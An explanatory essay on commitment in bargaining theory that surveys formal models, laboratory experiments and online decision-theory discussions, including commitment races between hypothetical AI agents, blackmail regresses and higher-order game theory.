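But neither party has a reason to stop at 0.9. If the first raises her demand to 1 while the second still tries for 0.9, she gains an extra 0.1 whenever she alone is bound and loses nothing otherwise. The second can reason the same way, and when both demand everything, trying to commit is dominant for every q below 1.

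### Why commitments clash

Vincent Crawford built the first formal model of Schelling's idea in 1982. In it, two parties make demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns how much she would lose by backing down, and then both decide whether to back down. A party might make a bold demand hoping that she will turn out to have a lot to lose by backing down and the other party will have little. If both have too much to lose, there is no deal.

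The illustration above resembles a case of Crawford's model in which a party either loses nothing by backing down or would lose too much to consider it. The illustration is more optimistic because it assumes that a party who isn't bound always gives way. In Crawford's model, a free party can pretend to be bound. Once both have demanded 0.9, a free party who expects other free parties to give way would average 0.45 by holding firm and 0.30 by giving way. In the equilibrium where both parties randomise in the same way, a free party gives way 40% of the time. Talks then fail in 64% of cases, and each party averages 0.18.

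Abhinay Muthoo's 1996 model removes the uncertainty. Each party knows in advance how much each of them would lose by backing down, and the loss grows with the size of the concession. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) note in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that the outcome is then efficient, and that commitment typically affects only who gets how much. Each party can work out which demands the other would abandon, so neither gains by making a demand that will end in a clash. The comparison suggests that breakdown in Crawford's model comes from not knowing who will give way, rather than from commitment itself.

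Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008. In their model, parties can stay flexible or pay a small cost to attempt a commitment, and two flexible parties divide the surplus in a known way. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, explains the reasoning for the case where commitments always succeed. Suppose two flexible parties would split a sum of 1 equally.

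1. Paying to commit to half or less makes no sense, because staying flexible always does better. So neither party expects the other to commit to half or less.
2. Suppose a party considers committing to 0.8. She could instead commit to the whole sum 80% of the time and stay flexible the other 20%. Against a flexible opponent, this averages 0.9 instead of 0.8, before costs. Against an opponent who commits to more than half, demanding 0.8 always ends in a clash, so the mixture does at least as well and costs less.
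3. The same argument works for any demand between half and the whole sum. The only choices left are to demand everything or to stay flexible.

Three outcomes remain. In two, one party takes everything while the other stays flexible. In the third, both randomise. If an attempt to commit reduces a party's payoff by 0.05, each randomising party demands everything 90% of the time, they clash in 81% of cases, and each gains 0.05 on average.

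If attempts to commit occasionally fail, the peaceful but lopsided deals disappear. Suppose one party is about to demand everything, and her attempt to commit will succeed nine times in ten. In those nine cases the other party gets nothing whatever he does. In the tenth, he gets half if he stayed flexible and everything if he committed successfully. So he tries too, as long as trying costs less than 0.045 of the total. Both then demand everything, and 81% of the time both commitments succeed and bargaining breaks down.

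In the 2008 model, breakdown is final. In *Tough negotiations* (2014), Ellingsen and Miettinen instead let commitments wear off at random. The parties start with incompatible offers, wait until one side's commitment lapses, and then agree. The terms are more equal when commitments tend to lapse sooner.

With more than two parties, whether bargaining is efficient can depend on the voting rule. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, each party can announce that it will reject any proposal giving it less than a certain share, and the announcement binds with some probability. If everyone has to agree, an inefficient equilibrium always exists. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because a proposer can build a majority without the parties that have demanded too much.

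### Commitments that seldom bind

In May 2015, the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance that his government would back down on pensions and labour issues in its talks with creditors. In July, he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all of his announced "red lines" in return for an €86 billion rescue package. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why negotiators make such announcements when most observers doubt they will follow through.

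In Tatur's basic model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and can try to commit to it. An attempt succeeds with only a small probability, and the other side sees the attempt but not whether it succeeded. If the prices are incompatible, a party who isn't committed can insist on their price or compromise. If both compromise, they settle at a price between their proposals. If only one does, they trade at the other's price. If both insist, there is no trade.

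Suppose each party's attempt to commit succeeds 5% of the time, and two parties who compromise meet in the middle. The seller asks for 52.5% of the surplus and the buyer offers her 47.5%. If her attempt fails and she compromises, she gets 50% when he is free and 47.5% when he is bound, or 49.875% on average. If she insists instead, she gets 52.5% when he is free and nothing when he is bound, which also averages 49.875%. If their demands were any further apart, she would prefer to insist. Their demands can therefore be only slightly incompatible, and trade fails only when both are bound, which happens once in 400 times.

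Commitments that are unlikely to bind can still affect how the surplus is divided. Under the same assumptions, a seller who is three times as likely to be bound as the buyer gets about three-quarters of the surplus, even when both probabilities are close to zero. Insisting is riskier for the buyer, so the seller can demand more before the buyer stops compromising.

The compromise in Tatur's model depends on the opening demands, whereas in Crawford's model two parties who back down receive a division fixed in advance. Tatur's model therefore better describes talks in which each side opens with a number. In 2015, for example, the German metalworkers' union demanded a rise of 5.5% in one region, the employers offered 2.2%, and they settled on 3.4%. Tatur's model also shows that uncertainty about who is bound need not cause many breakdowns, because when commitments rarely bind, neither side gains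 much from an extreme demand.

### When today's deal sets a precedent

Pei considers two parties who divide a new surplus in every period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a share, from half of the surplus to all of it. Incompatible commitments destroy that period's surplus. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they reached without a clash.

This means a party loses much more by conceding. Suppose the parties have been splitting the surplus equally, and one of them stays flexible in a period when the other commits to demanding all of it. She gets nothing in that period, and because this division becomes the new precedent, she also gets nothing in every later period when both stay flexible. To get back to equal shares, she has to make a commitment of her own and risk a clash.

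Pei shows that when the parties are patient enough and the cost of committing is low enough, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period. They don't do so in every period because, if both were certain to commit to half, either could save the cost by staying flexible, and the other would then be tempted to demand everything and set a new precedent. So each occasionally stays flexible and occasionally demands everything, but does so less often as patience increases and the cost falls.

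The equal commitments here protect against exploitation and cause very little waste. But Pei proves only that such equilibria exist. Others are much less efficient, and the proof does not guarantee that two bargainers would find a good one. A bad precedent can also be hard to undo, since in these equilibria a party who already gets nearly everything can expect to continue to do so. If the precedent changes for reasons outside the parties' control, the 2008 result holds again, and neither party ever commits to less than the whole surplus.

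### The race to commit first

Daniel Kokotajlo described the wider problem in a 2019 online essay, *The Commitment Races problem*. The problem concerns agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how they came to face their current options. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they worry enough about their reputation. Whichever agent commits first can control what the other does, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

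He counts a commitment as "first" if the other agent has learned of it before making its own choice. Signing earlier doesn't help if the other side signs before hearing of it, as with the buyer and seller who bargained by letter. A commitment can even count as first when it is made later. Suppose that on Monday Bill correctly works out what Ann will sign on Friday, and gives way. Ann's commitment was first because Bill knew of it when he chose, even though she hadn't signed it yet.

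Early commitments are dangerous because agents make them in ignorance. Kokotajlo compares the situation to a game in which two players would both gain by continuing, but each gains more by stopping just before the other. Agents do better collectively if they learn about the world and each other before they bind themselves, but each does better individually by binding itself sooner. He admits there is something silly about two supposedly rational agents racing to limit their own options.

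One objection is that any agent clever enough to make such commitments would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that the race pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough to see the mistake. Adopting an updateless policy early doesn't avoid this, because it amounts to making many commitments at once. When he first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless himself, and he was later glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

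Another objection is that ruinous threats are rare among people, but Kokotajlo was mainly concerned with advanced AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves by changing their own code and might have less reason to worry about retaliation or reputation. He remembers a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it. He wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem, though, and his essay doesn't estimate how often they would end badly. In Muthoo's and Tatur's models, the power to commit leads to disaster only if the parties are also unsure of each other's position and their commitments bind fairly often.

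### Two standards of fairness that can't both be met

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems that aren't trying to exploit anyone think briefly about bargaining and bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Years later they meet and discover that they defined bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so they end up at war.

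The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are two standard formulas for a fair division. The Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could gain. When two people who care only about money split $10, both formulas give each person $5. They can give different divisions when the possible gains are less symmetrical.

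Suppose an agreement can give player 1 any gain u₁ up to 10, and player 2 any gain u₂ up to 10 − u₁/2. Each point player 1 gains lowers the most player 2 can get by half a point. Without an agreement, both get zero.

- Under the Nash solution, the product u₁ × (10 − u₁/2) keeps rising until u₁ reaches its limit of 10. Player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 5, for a product of 50.
- Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the most that either player could gain is 10, so their gains have to be equal. Setting u = 10 − u/2 gives about 6.67 each. The product is only about 44.4.

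If player 1 insists on his Nash share of 10, player 2 can get at most 5. If player 2 insists on her Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 6.67, player 1 can get at most 6.67, so no agreement satisfies both. Each can cite a reputable bargaining solution to argue that the other is demanding too much. If both have committed to punishing excessive demands, they may end up with payoffs well below zero.

Whether the players clash depends on which standard each one holds. If player 1 wanted only his Kalai-Smorodinsky share and player 2 only her Nash share, they would need 6.67 and 5, which leaves something over. Bargainers are more likely to clash when each has settled on the formula that favours them, as they may well do if they choose it while thinking about their own prospects.

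Accepting unfair offers some of the time would make the clash less damaging. If player 2 thinks player 1 deserves 6.67 and he demands 10, she can accept with a probability just under two-thirds. He then averages a little under 6.67, and she averages about 3.33 instead of nothing.

Studying commitment more closely doesn't settle which standard to use. In Tatur's model, when the two sides are equally able to commit, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as commitments become weaker. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, parties face a penalty for backing down from their demands. As that penalty becomes very large, the outcome approaches the Kalai solution, a related formula that keeps the two gains in a fixed proportion. If the proportion is equal, this solution also gives each player 6.67 in the example.

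### What people do when they can commit

Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitment in the laboratory with 288 students in Jena, Germany. A proposer and a responder had €12 to divide. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing, so the surplus was €10. Participants kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner each time.

The students played one of three games. In the ordinary ultimatum game, the responder set the smallest offer she would accept, and the proposer made his offer without seeing that minimum. In the second game, the responder could bind herself to a minimum that the proposer saw before making his offer. In the third, both players could bind themselves at the same time, and each saw the other's commitment before the proposer made his offer. Commitments were always binding.

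If everyone cared only about money, the proposer would keep the whole €12 in the ultimatum game. In the second game, the responder would commit to €10 and leave him with the €2 he could get anyway. The same should happen in the third game, because a proposer can only lose by committing. If he commits to €6 and finds that the responder has committed to €7, they make no deal. If he had not committed, he could have offered her €7 and kept €5.

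The responders used their commitments, but nobody demanded €10. The average demand was about €6.40, close to half the total, while proposers in the ultimatum game often tried to keep much more than half. In the third game, proposers also committed, contrary to the prediction. By the end, nearly all commitments on both sides were €5 or €6.

In the last rounds, agreement was also about 21 percentage points more likely in the second game than in the ultimatum game, and about 26 points more likely in the third. The responders' estimated earnings in the final round were more than €2 higher than in the ultimatum game, while the proposers' were about the same, so the responders' extra money came mostly from deals that would otherwise have failed. Over all rounds, proposers and responders in the second game earned about the same. Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that the responders earned more, but they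 found no difference in their own statistical comparison.

A dislike of unequal outcomes doesn't fully explain this, since it should have restrained the proposers in the ultimatum game just as much. Chlaß and Miettinen suggest that people also care about how many options others leave them. A responder who commits to €10 takes away nearly all of the proposer's choices, and the proposer may refuse out of spite. A commitment to €6 still leaves the proposer a fair deal.

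The students could easily have had a conflict like the one in Kokotajlo's example. Splitting the €12 equally gives each of them €6, while splitting the €10 surplus equally gives the proposer €7 and the responder €5. A proposer who committed to €7 and a responder who committed to €6 would have needed €13. Instead, they came to share the simpler standard, and the chance of a deal in the third game rose by about two percentage points per round. They had 16 low-stakes attempts to learn this, an opportunity that two parties don't have if they bind themselves once, before they have met.

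Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders chose a minimum and a cost of backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when the cost was high enough to make the minimum credible. But responders committed in much the same way whether or not they had learned of a commitment by the proposer, which suggests that a party who commits first can't count on the other side to adjust.

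Some commitments weaken the person who makes them. In *To Commit or not to Commit?*, Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014) had pairs bargain over whether both would contribute to a project that benefited them both. One player proposed a payment in either direction, and the other accepted or refused. In the simplest version, responders accepted 72% of proposals when the proposer's contribution was still open, but only 36% when the researchers had fixed it in advance. A player already bound to contribute can't threaten to withhold the contribution and has less to gain from a deal.

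### The blindfolded driver

If being first means not having learned of the other side's commitment, a player can stay first by refusing to learn of it. Suppose Bill puts on a blindfold before a game of Chicken, and Ann sees him do it. If she then throws her steering wheel out of the window, she commits herself to driving straight, but Bill won't know, so it can't make him swerve.

A blindfold doesn't guarantee Bill a win, because Ann still has to guess whether he will swerve. If she is confident that he will drive straight, her best response is to swerve, and he gets 1. If neither can predict the other, they are choosing simultaneously, and each averages −0.1 in the equilibrium where both randomise. That is still better for Bill than the −1 he would get by seeing her discarded steering wheel and swerving.

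This only works if Ann sees the blindfold before she commits. If Bill wears it secretly, she will throw out her steering wheel, believing that he can see her. He is then in the same danger as before, but no longer knows it. Refusing to look is itself a commitment, because Bill gives up the chance to respond to Ann. She has to know about the refusal, and it has to be hard to reverse. If she thinks he will peek at the last moment, she can throw out her wheel and wait for him to look.

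A blindfold is also dangerous when some drivers have already committed. Suppose Bill is known to drive straight whenever he is blindfolded. Drivers who see this in time swerve, and he gets 1. But a share r of drivers have already thrown out their steering wheels, and when he meets one he crashes and gets −10. He averages 1 − 11r, whereas a driver who always looks and gives way gets −1. The blindfold is better only if r is below about 18%. If the payoff from a crash is −100 instead of −10, r has to be below about 2%.

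Covering one's eyes may not be enough, since in Kokotajlo's account agents can also learn about each other by reasoning. If Bill can work out that Ann will discard her steering wheel, he knows without seeing it. To stay ignorant, he would have to choose his policy before thinking about what she will do, and she would have to be able to tell that he had. It would be strange for a careful bargainer to want this, because thinking about the other side is also how he would find out that they were about to crash.

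### Choosing not to see a demand

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested a milder form of refusing to observe the other side's commitment with 254 participants in Copenhagen. A first mover and then a second mover each demanded a share of 100 points. If the demands added up to 100 or less, each player got their demand, and otherwise both got nothing.

When two players are dividing 100, a second mover who sees a demand for 90 can take 10 or nothing, so the first mover has the same advantage as a proposer in an ultimatum game. If the second mover can't see the demand, the first mover can't use it to push her into accepting less. Any two demands that add up to 100 are then an equilibrium, and 50 each is the obvious choice.

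The experiment had four versions, each lasting 15 rounds with changing partners. In the main version, the second mover decided whether to see the first mover's demand, and the first mover learned her decision before making his demand. In another, she made the same decision but he didn't learn it. In a third, she decided only after he had made his demand. In the fourth, she always saw the demand.

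When first movers knew whether second movers would look, second movers refused to look 71% of the time on average. The share rose from less than 40% in the first round to more than 85% by the end. Second movers refused only 18% of the time when first movers didn't know, and only 11% when second movers decided after the demand. The table shows the average points for the first mover, then the second.

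| | Second mover looks | Second mover refuses to look |
|---|---|---|
| **First mover knows her decision** | 45.9, 31.2 | 46.1, 46.3 |
| **She decides beforehand, but he doesn't know** | 46.6, 33.7 | 23.8, 21.4 |
| **She decides after his demand** | 46.3, 34.6 | 28.3, 25.9 |

When the first mover knew that the second mover had refused to look at his demand, she earned about 15 points more on average and he earned no less. He demanded exactly 50 in 90% of these cases, and she did in 88%. When she looked, he demanded 63 on average, but second movers often responded to large demands by asking for more than was left. In the version where they always saw the demand, 70% of them did this when the first mover asked for 80. So a first mover who knew of a refusal gave up a larger share in theory, but far fewer of his deals failed.

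Refusing to observe the first mover's demand hurt both players when he didn't know about the refusal. He still demanded about 60, she typically asked for about half, and they often ended up with nothing. The second movers seem to have understood this danger from the start.

They took longer to see the advantage of refusing openly. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), an earlier account of the same experiment, attributes this to a habit of assuming that information is always good. The habit usually serves people well, but in this game they gave it up only after losing points.

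The second movers chose whether to look, so those who refused may have differed from those who looked. The game also favored refusing, because an equal split of 100 points is easy to find without seeing anything, and players who clashed lost only that round's points. Most importantly, the first mover always learned of the refusal before he made his demand, and he could not commit beforehand to demanding 60 whether or not the second mover looked. With that option, he could have ignored her refusal, just as she had ignored his demand.

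## Why each commitment to ignore commitments invites another

A first mover who demands 60 whether or not the second mover looks is ignoring her commitment not to look. She could have guarded against this by committing even earlier to demand half from anyone who ignores that commitment, and he could have prepared for that too. Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*, a 2010 LessWrong post, describes a simple case of this regress. Armstrong took the case from a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop.

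### The baron and the countess

Baron Chastity has had an affair with the Countess of Rectitude, and he demands money to keep it secret. She decides whether to pay, and then he decides whether to reveal the affair. Revealing it would hurt him as much as her. The table shows his payoff first.

| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron reveals** | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| **Baron stays silent** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

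He is better off by 100 if he stays silent, whether or not she has paid, so she can safely refuse as long as he remains free to choose. To get any money, he has to commit beforehand to one of four tactics, each of which specifies what he will do if she pays and what he will do if she refuses.

| Tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best response | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Refuse | 0, 0 |
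| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Refuse | −100, −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Silent | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | Pay | 10, −10 |

The baron judges each tactic by supposing that the countess knows he has adopted it and chooses her best response, and by this test only blackmail earns him anything. Armstrong remarks that the baron could threaten to burn down his own palace as well, since he expects her to pay.

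The baron wins because Armstrong assumes that the countess takes his tactic as fixed and can only pay or refuse, while he can choose a tactic that depends on what she does. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Armstrong argues that two people can't hold it over each other, because each would have to be right that the other takes their choice as fixed. But a third person could hold it over the baron. The countess's brother, an archduke, might announce that he will shoot the baron for blackmailing her or for revealing the affair anyway.

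In the comments, Yudkowsky said the model shows only that a countess designed in a particular way will pay, and that she could instead decide not to pay, whatever the baron does. He thought the answer was probably to "respond to offers, not to threats". Armstrong replied that nobody yet had a decision procedure that reliably did this.

### How the regress builds

Suppose the countess can bind herself too.

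1. She commits to never paying a blackmailer. If the baron knows this, blackmail would get him −100 and silence gets him 0, so he leaves her alone.
2. He commits to blackmailing her and carrying out the threat even if she has committed to never paying. If she learns of this while she is still free, she pays, because she would rather lose 10 than 100.
3. She commits to refusing anyone who has bound himself to disregard refusals. If he learns of this in time, he has no reason to bind himself.
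4. He commits to blackmailing her even if she has made that commitment too.

They could go on like this indefinitely. Each new commitment helps only if the other side learns of it while still free to respond. If both are already bound, he reveals the affair and they each lose 100.

In a later online example, newly elected mayors have a hypnotist make them unable to give in to blackmail. On election night, the local crime boss sends the next mayor a video of himself being hypnotized to blackmail the mayor regardless. Once the mayor has watched it, getting hypnotized can only make things worse. One reader pointed out that anyone planning to run for mayor could commit beforehand never to open a video from a crime boss.

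Readers of *The Blackmail Equation* suggested harsher commitments. The countess could commit to revealing the affair herself if the baron blackmails her. Or she could pay him and then blackmail him with the same secret to get her money back. One reader expected a "precommitment arms race" that would continue until one side gave way or they made each other miserable.

In another discussion, someone imagined a blackmailer who commits to choosing his victims regardless of how they will respond. Someone else objected that this commitment isn't symmetrical with refusing to pay, because threatening people who won't pay defeats the blackmailer's purpose. Whether it does depends on how many people pay. With the baron's payoffs, threatening everyone is worthwhile only if more than 10 in 11 pay, but if he lost only 1 by carrying out a threat, more than 1 in 11 would be enough.

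One reader tried to cover the whole regress with a single policy. The countess would pay only a blackmailer who would have threatened her even if he had been certain she would refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made him that way. Another reader objected that she would then pay any ordinary blackmailer. The first answered that ordinary blackmailers leave people alone if they know they won't be paid. This policy requires her to know how he became a blackmailer, much as the driver in an earlier example had to know whether somebody had pushed the boulder.

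### Whether "first" means anything

The same readers argued about who wins such a contest. One said that whoever commits first wins, because a commitment by the countess is useless once the baron has bound himself. Another denied that anyone commits first, arguing that a person's character, like a program's code, already determines what they would do in every situation, including when they learn of a threat, and that announcing a commitment only tells others what the person would already do.

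A third reader, like Kokotajlo later, called a side "first" if the other side learned of its commitment before making its own. This definition makes the dispute easier to resolve. A narrow commitment, such as never paying Baron Chastity, can come too late to help the countess. But if she has a complete policy, with a response to everything he might commit to, the timing of his commitment doesn't matter.

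However, complete policies can still clash. If his policy is to blackmail her whatever hers is, and her policy is to refuse whatever his is, they both lose 100, although neither committed first. So the two sides' choice of policies still matters, even if the order in which they commit no longer does.

### Levels of policy

Policies that respond to other policies form a hierarchy, which is easiest to see in a simple division of $10. Ann and Bill each demand a whole number of dollars from 1 to 9. If their demands add up to $10 or less, each gets what they demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. Let D be the set of nine possible demands and Pₙ the set of level-n policies. Then

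P₀ = D, and Pₙ is the set of all functions from Pₙ₋₁ to D, for n ≥ 1.

A level-0 policy is a fixed demand, and a level-n policy gives a demand for every level-(n−1) policy the other side might have. A fixed demand can also count as a policy at any higher level, one that makes the same demand whatever the other side's policy is. Suppose that above level 0, each player wants as much money as possible.

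- At level 0, Bill demands $5 whatever Ann does.
- At level 1, Ann sees Bill's fixed demand and takes what is left. She demands $5 if he demands $5, and $1 if he demands $9.
- At level 2, Bill sees that Ann takes whatever is left. He considers how she would respond to each of his possible demands, and chooses $9.
- At level 3, Ann sees that Bill exploits anyone who adjusts to him but takes what is left by someone who won't adjust. She fixes her demand at $9, and he takes $1.

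A level-4 Bill could do the same to a level-3 Ann. The number of policies grows too quickly for anyone to go through them one by one. There are nine fixed demands and 387,420,489 level-1 policies, and the number of level-2 policies has more than 369 million digits.

Being one level higher doesn't always help. If Bill's fixed demand is $9, a level-1 Ann gets only $1, and so does anyone at a higher level who chooses the best reply to his demand. Understanding Bill perfectly would get Ann more than $1 only if he would respond to her.

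Also, no policy is best against every opponent. Suppose one opponent always demands $9. Another finds out how Ann would respond to a fixed demand of $9, then demands $9 if she would give way and $1 if she wouldn't. If she gives way to fixed demands, she gets $1 from each opponent. If she holds firm, she gets nothing from the first and up to $9 from the second. No policy can get both $1 from the first and $9 from the second. If a share x of the people she meets are like the second opponent and the rest are like the first, holding firm earns her up to $9x on average, which can beat the $1 from giving way only if x is above 1/9.

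### Threats as higher-level policies

The LessWrong writer Diffractor, in *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, describes a richer hierarchy in which a player from level 3 upwards chooses a lower-level policy instead of a single action. This allows for threats, since a threat is a rule for responding to what someone does.

Diffractor's example adds a nuclear weapon to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If either player fires the weapon, both get by far their worst outcome. A level-3 player facing someone who gives in to threats can commit to firing if the other player defects and to defecting if the other player cooperates. A level-4 player foresees this and adopts a policy that gives nobody a reason to make such threats. On this account, ignoring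 threats is itself a higher-level policy, and level-5 players can respond to it.

A player can use this power fairly or greedily. In the $10 game, a level-3 Ann could commit to demanding $5 if Bill demands $5 or less, and $9 if he demands more. His best response is then to demand $5. She could instead commit to demanding $9 whatever he does, and his best response would be to demand $1.

Nisan, another LessWrong writer, gives an example in *My take on higher-order game theory*. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, one player commits to cooperating with a probability equal to 51% of the other player's probability of cooperating. Suppose two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. The other player's best response is to cooperate for certain. The committed player then averages 2.49 and the other averages 1.02, barely more than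 if both had defected. So a commitment that makes cooperation possible can also let the player who makes it take almost all of the gain.

### Two players at the same level

If one player is exactly one level above the other, they can work out their policies step by step until each has an action. Diffractor is dissatisfied with the hierarchy mainly because it has no natural place for equals.

In the $10 game, two level-1 players each need to know the other's demand before making their own. Nine pairs of demands add up to $10, from $1 and $9 to $9 and $1, and in every pair both players are making a best response. The players' policies don't determine which pair they end up with. Nisan handles players at the same level by finding beliefs that would make both right about each other, then assuming the worst case for the player in question. In this game, that guarantees a player only $1.

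Two level-2 players do worse, because each expects the other to accept whatever is left, so both demand $9 and get nothing. A player could instead try to find out the other's level and go one higher, but if both do this, neither ever finishes.

Diffractor considers giving each player policies at two adjacent levels, so that either could lead or follow. But the result then depends on whether the players work it out with Ann or Bill leading, since the leader gets $9. Adding a third player also causes trouble, even when one of the three is a level above the other two, because once she has fixed her policy, the other two are left with a game between equals.

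Another proposal, by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, does give equals a defined result. Each player has a randomised rule for revising a simpler policy in response to the other's. Repeating these revisions produces a stable long-run pattern, and a pair of simpler policies is drawn from it. The process repeats with those policies until only actions are left. Diffractor notes that little else is known about this proposal. Nothing guarantees that Ann and Bill's pattern would favour $5 each, or that they would agree to use the procedure.

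### When the simpler player wins

In 2009, LessWrong writers noticed the advantage of not responding and called it the "stupid winner" problem. Two superintelligent AI systems dividing $10 can presumably agree to take $5 each. But a human facing one of them can demand $9, expecting it to predict his demand and settle for $1. His inability to predict the AI system seems to have helped him.

Wei Dai, who helped to develop the updateless approach, gave a sharper example. An organiser supplies two programs, and a contestant designs a third. The organiser draws two of the three at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither is given its opponent's identity. Each program gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. The organiser's programs cooperate when they calculate that their opponent's reasoning matches their own.

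Suppose the contestant submits a program that always defects. Each of the organiser's programs is equally likely to face the other one or the defector. Cooperating earns it an average of 2.5 (half of 5, plus half of 0), while defecting would earn it 1, so it cooperates. The defector gets 6, whereas a third program like the other two would have got only 5.

In another of Dai's examples, two similar players move in turn in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the second has enough computing power to simulate the first. Once the second player has calculated the first player's move, she can't learn anything more about it from her own choice, so she defects. He expects this and defects too. Both would have done better if she hadn't calculated his move. Another participant asked how he could expect this, given that he can't simulate her. The same question arises about the human who demands $9. He needs a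 good reason to believe the AI system will adjust to him, and if he is wrong, he gets nothing.

Choosing to be simple is also less attractive when others can do the same. In the $10 game, suppose some people always demand $9, while everyone else adjusts to them and splits equally with one another. Always demanding $9 earns more than adjusting until 80% of people do it, at which point both groups average only $1.80. One participant in the 2009 debate called being first mover a limited resource. He added that imitating a naturally stubborn person may not help, because others can suspect a ploy and may then stop giving way to people who really are stubborn.

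Yudkowsky doubted that the problem was real. A guiding idea of his decision theory was that more knowledge, computing power or self-control shouldn't harm a rational agent. That is a reasonable aim, but it may not be achievable. A more capable player can always refuse to adjust to someone who demands $9, but then she loses the $1 she would have got by accepting. She gains from refusing only if enough other people see her policy and stop demanding $9 because of it.

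### Holmes and Moriarty

Game theory has dealt with a regress like this since its beginnings. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern discussed an example in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, from where he can escape to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, follows on a special train. Each must choose whether to get off at Dover or at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, without knowing the other's choice. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty expects Holmes to reason this way, he should get off at Canterbury too, in which case Holmes should go on to Dover.

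Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave Moriarty 100 if they get off at the same station, −50 if Holmes reaches Dover alone, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover. Holmes gets the opposite of whatever Moriarty gets. No pair of definite choices is stable, because one of them would always want to switch. But a stable pair of probabilities exists:

- Holmes gets off at Canterbury 60% of the time and goes on to Dover 40% of the time.
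- Moriarty goes to Dover 60% of the time and gets off at Canterbury 40% of the time.

If Moriarty goes to Dover, he catches Holmes there 40% of the time and averages 40. If he gets off at Canterbury, he averages 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50, which is also 40. He can't average more than 40 even if he knows Holmes's probabilities. They end up at the same station 48% of the time.

Morgenstern used the example in 1935 to argue that only an arbitrary decision, not reasoning, could end the chain of guesses. Mixed strategies end it because neither man gains by thinking one step further.

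This solution works poorly in bargaining because Ann and Bill, unlike Holmes and Moriarty, can gain together. They have $10 to share and nine stable ways to divide all of it. They could also randomise between demanding $1 and $9, but in equilibrium each would demand $9 eight times out of nine, so they would clash 79% of the time and average $1 each.

Another difference is that Holmes has to hide his choice, because Moriarty will follow him if he finds out, whereas a bargainer who has committed to demanding $9 wants everybody to know it. Mixed strategies help Holmes because they make him unpredictable, but a bargainer usually wants the other side to predict what she will do.

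### How many steps people take

In experiments, people seldom follow this kind of reasoning very far. Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein tested it in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012). Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. The table compares what 108 students asked for with the proportions in the game's equilibrium.

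| Request | Steps of reasoning | Students | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 5% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 10% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 15% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 20% |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 25% |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 25% |
| 14 | 6 | 6% | 0% |
| 13 | 7 | 3% | 0% |
| 12 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 9 | 4% | 0% |

About three-quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, as if they had taken between one and three steps. Against this group, the best request was 17, which would have earned 23 shekels on average. About a third of the students chose it. The worst request was 11, which meant taking every possible step. It would have earned just 11 shekels, because nobody asked for 12.

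These steps differ from the levels of policy in the $10 game. The students were guessing how far a stranger would reason, while a level-2 player sees the other side's policy and responds to it. The students also risked little, since they received what they asked for even if they guessed wrong. The experiment suggests that people usually stop reasoning early, but it doesn't show that they would agree in a negotiation, because two people who both stop after deciding to demand $9 still get nothing.

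### Rock-paper-scissors and the halting problem

Online readers compared the regress to rock-paper-scissors and to the halting problem. In rock-paper-scissors, at least one player would always rather have chosen a different move. But the $10 game has no endless cycle of best responses, because any two demands that add up to $10 are stable. In both games, no policy does best against everyone, as the example of the two opponents proved.

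One participant pointed out that someone with fixed beliefs about her opponents and a finite number of options must have at least one option that is no worse than any other. She can therefore choose without finishing the regress, but her best choice may change if her opponents learn what she has chosen and adapt. Another participant suggested that if a strategy's difficulty counts against it, there might be a best strategy, just as there is a biggest number that a person can write down in thirty seconds.

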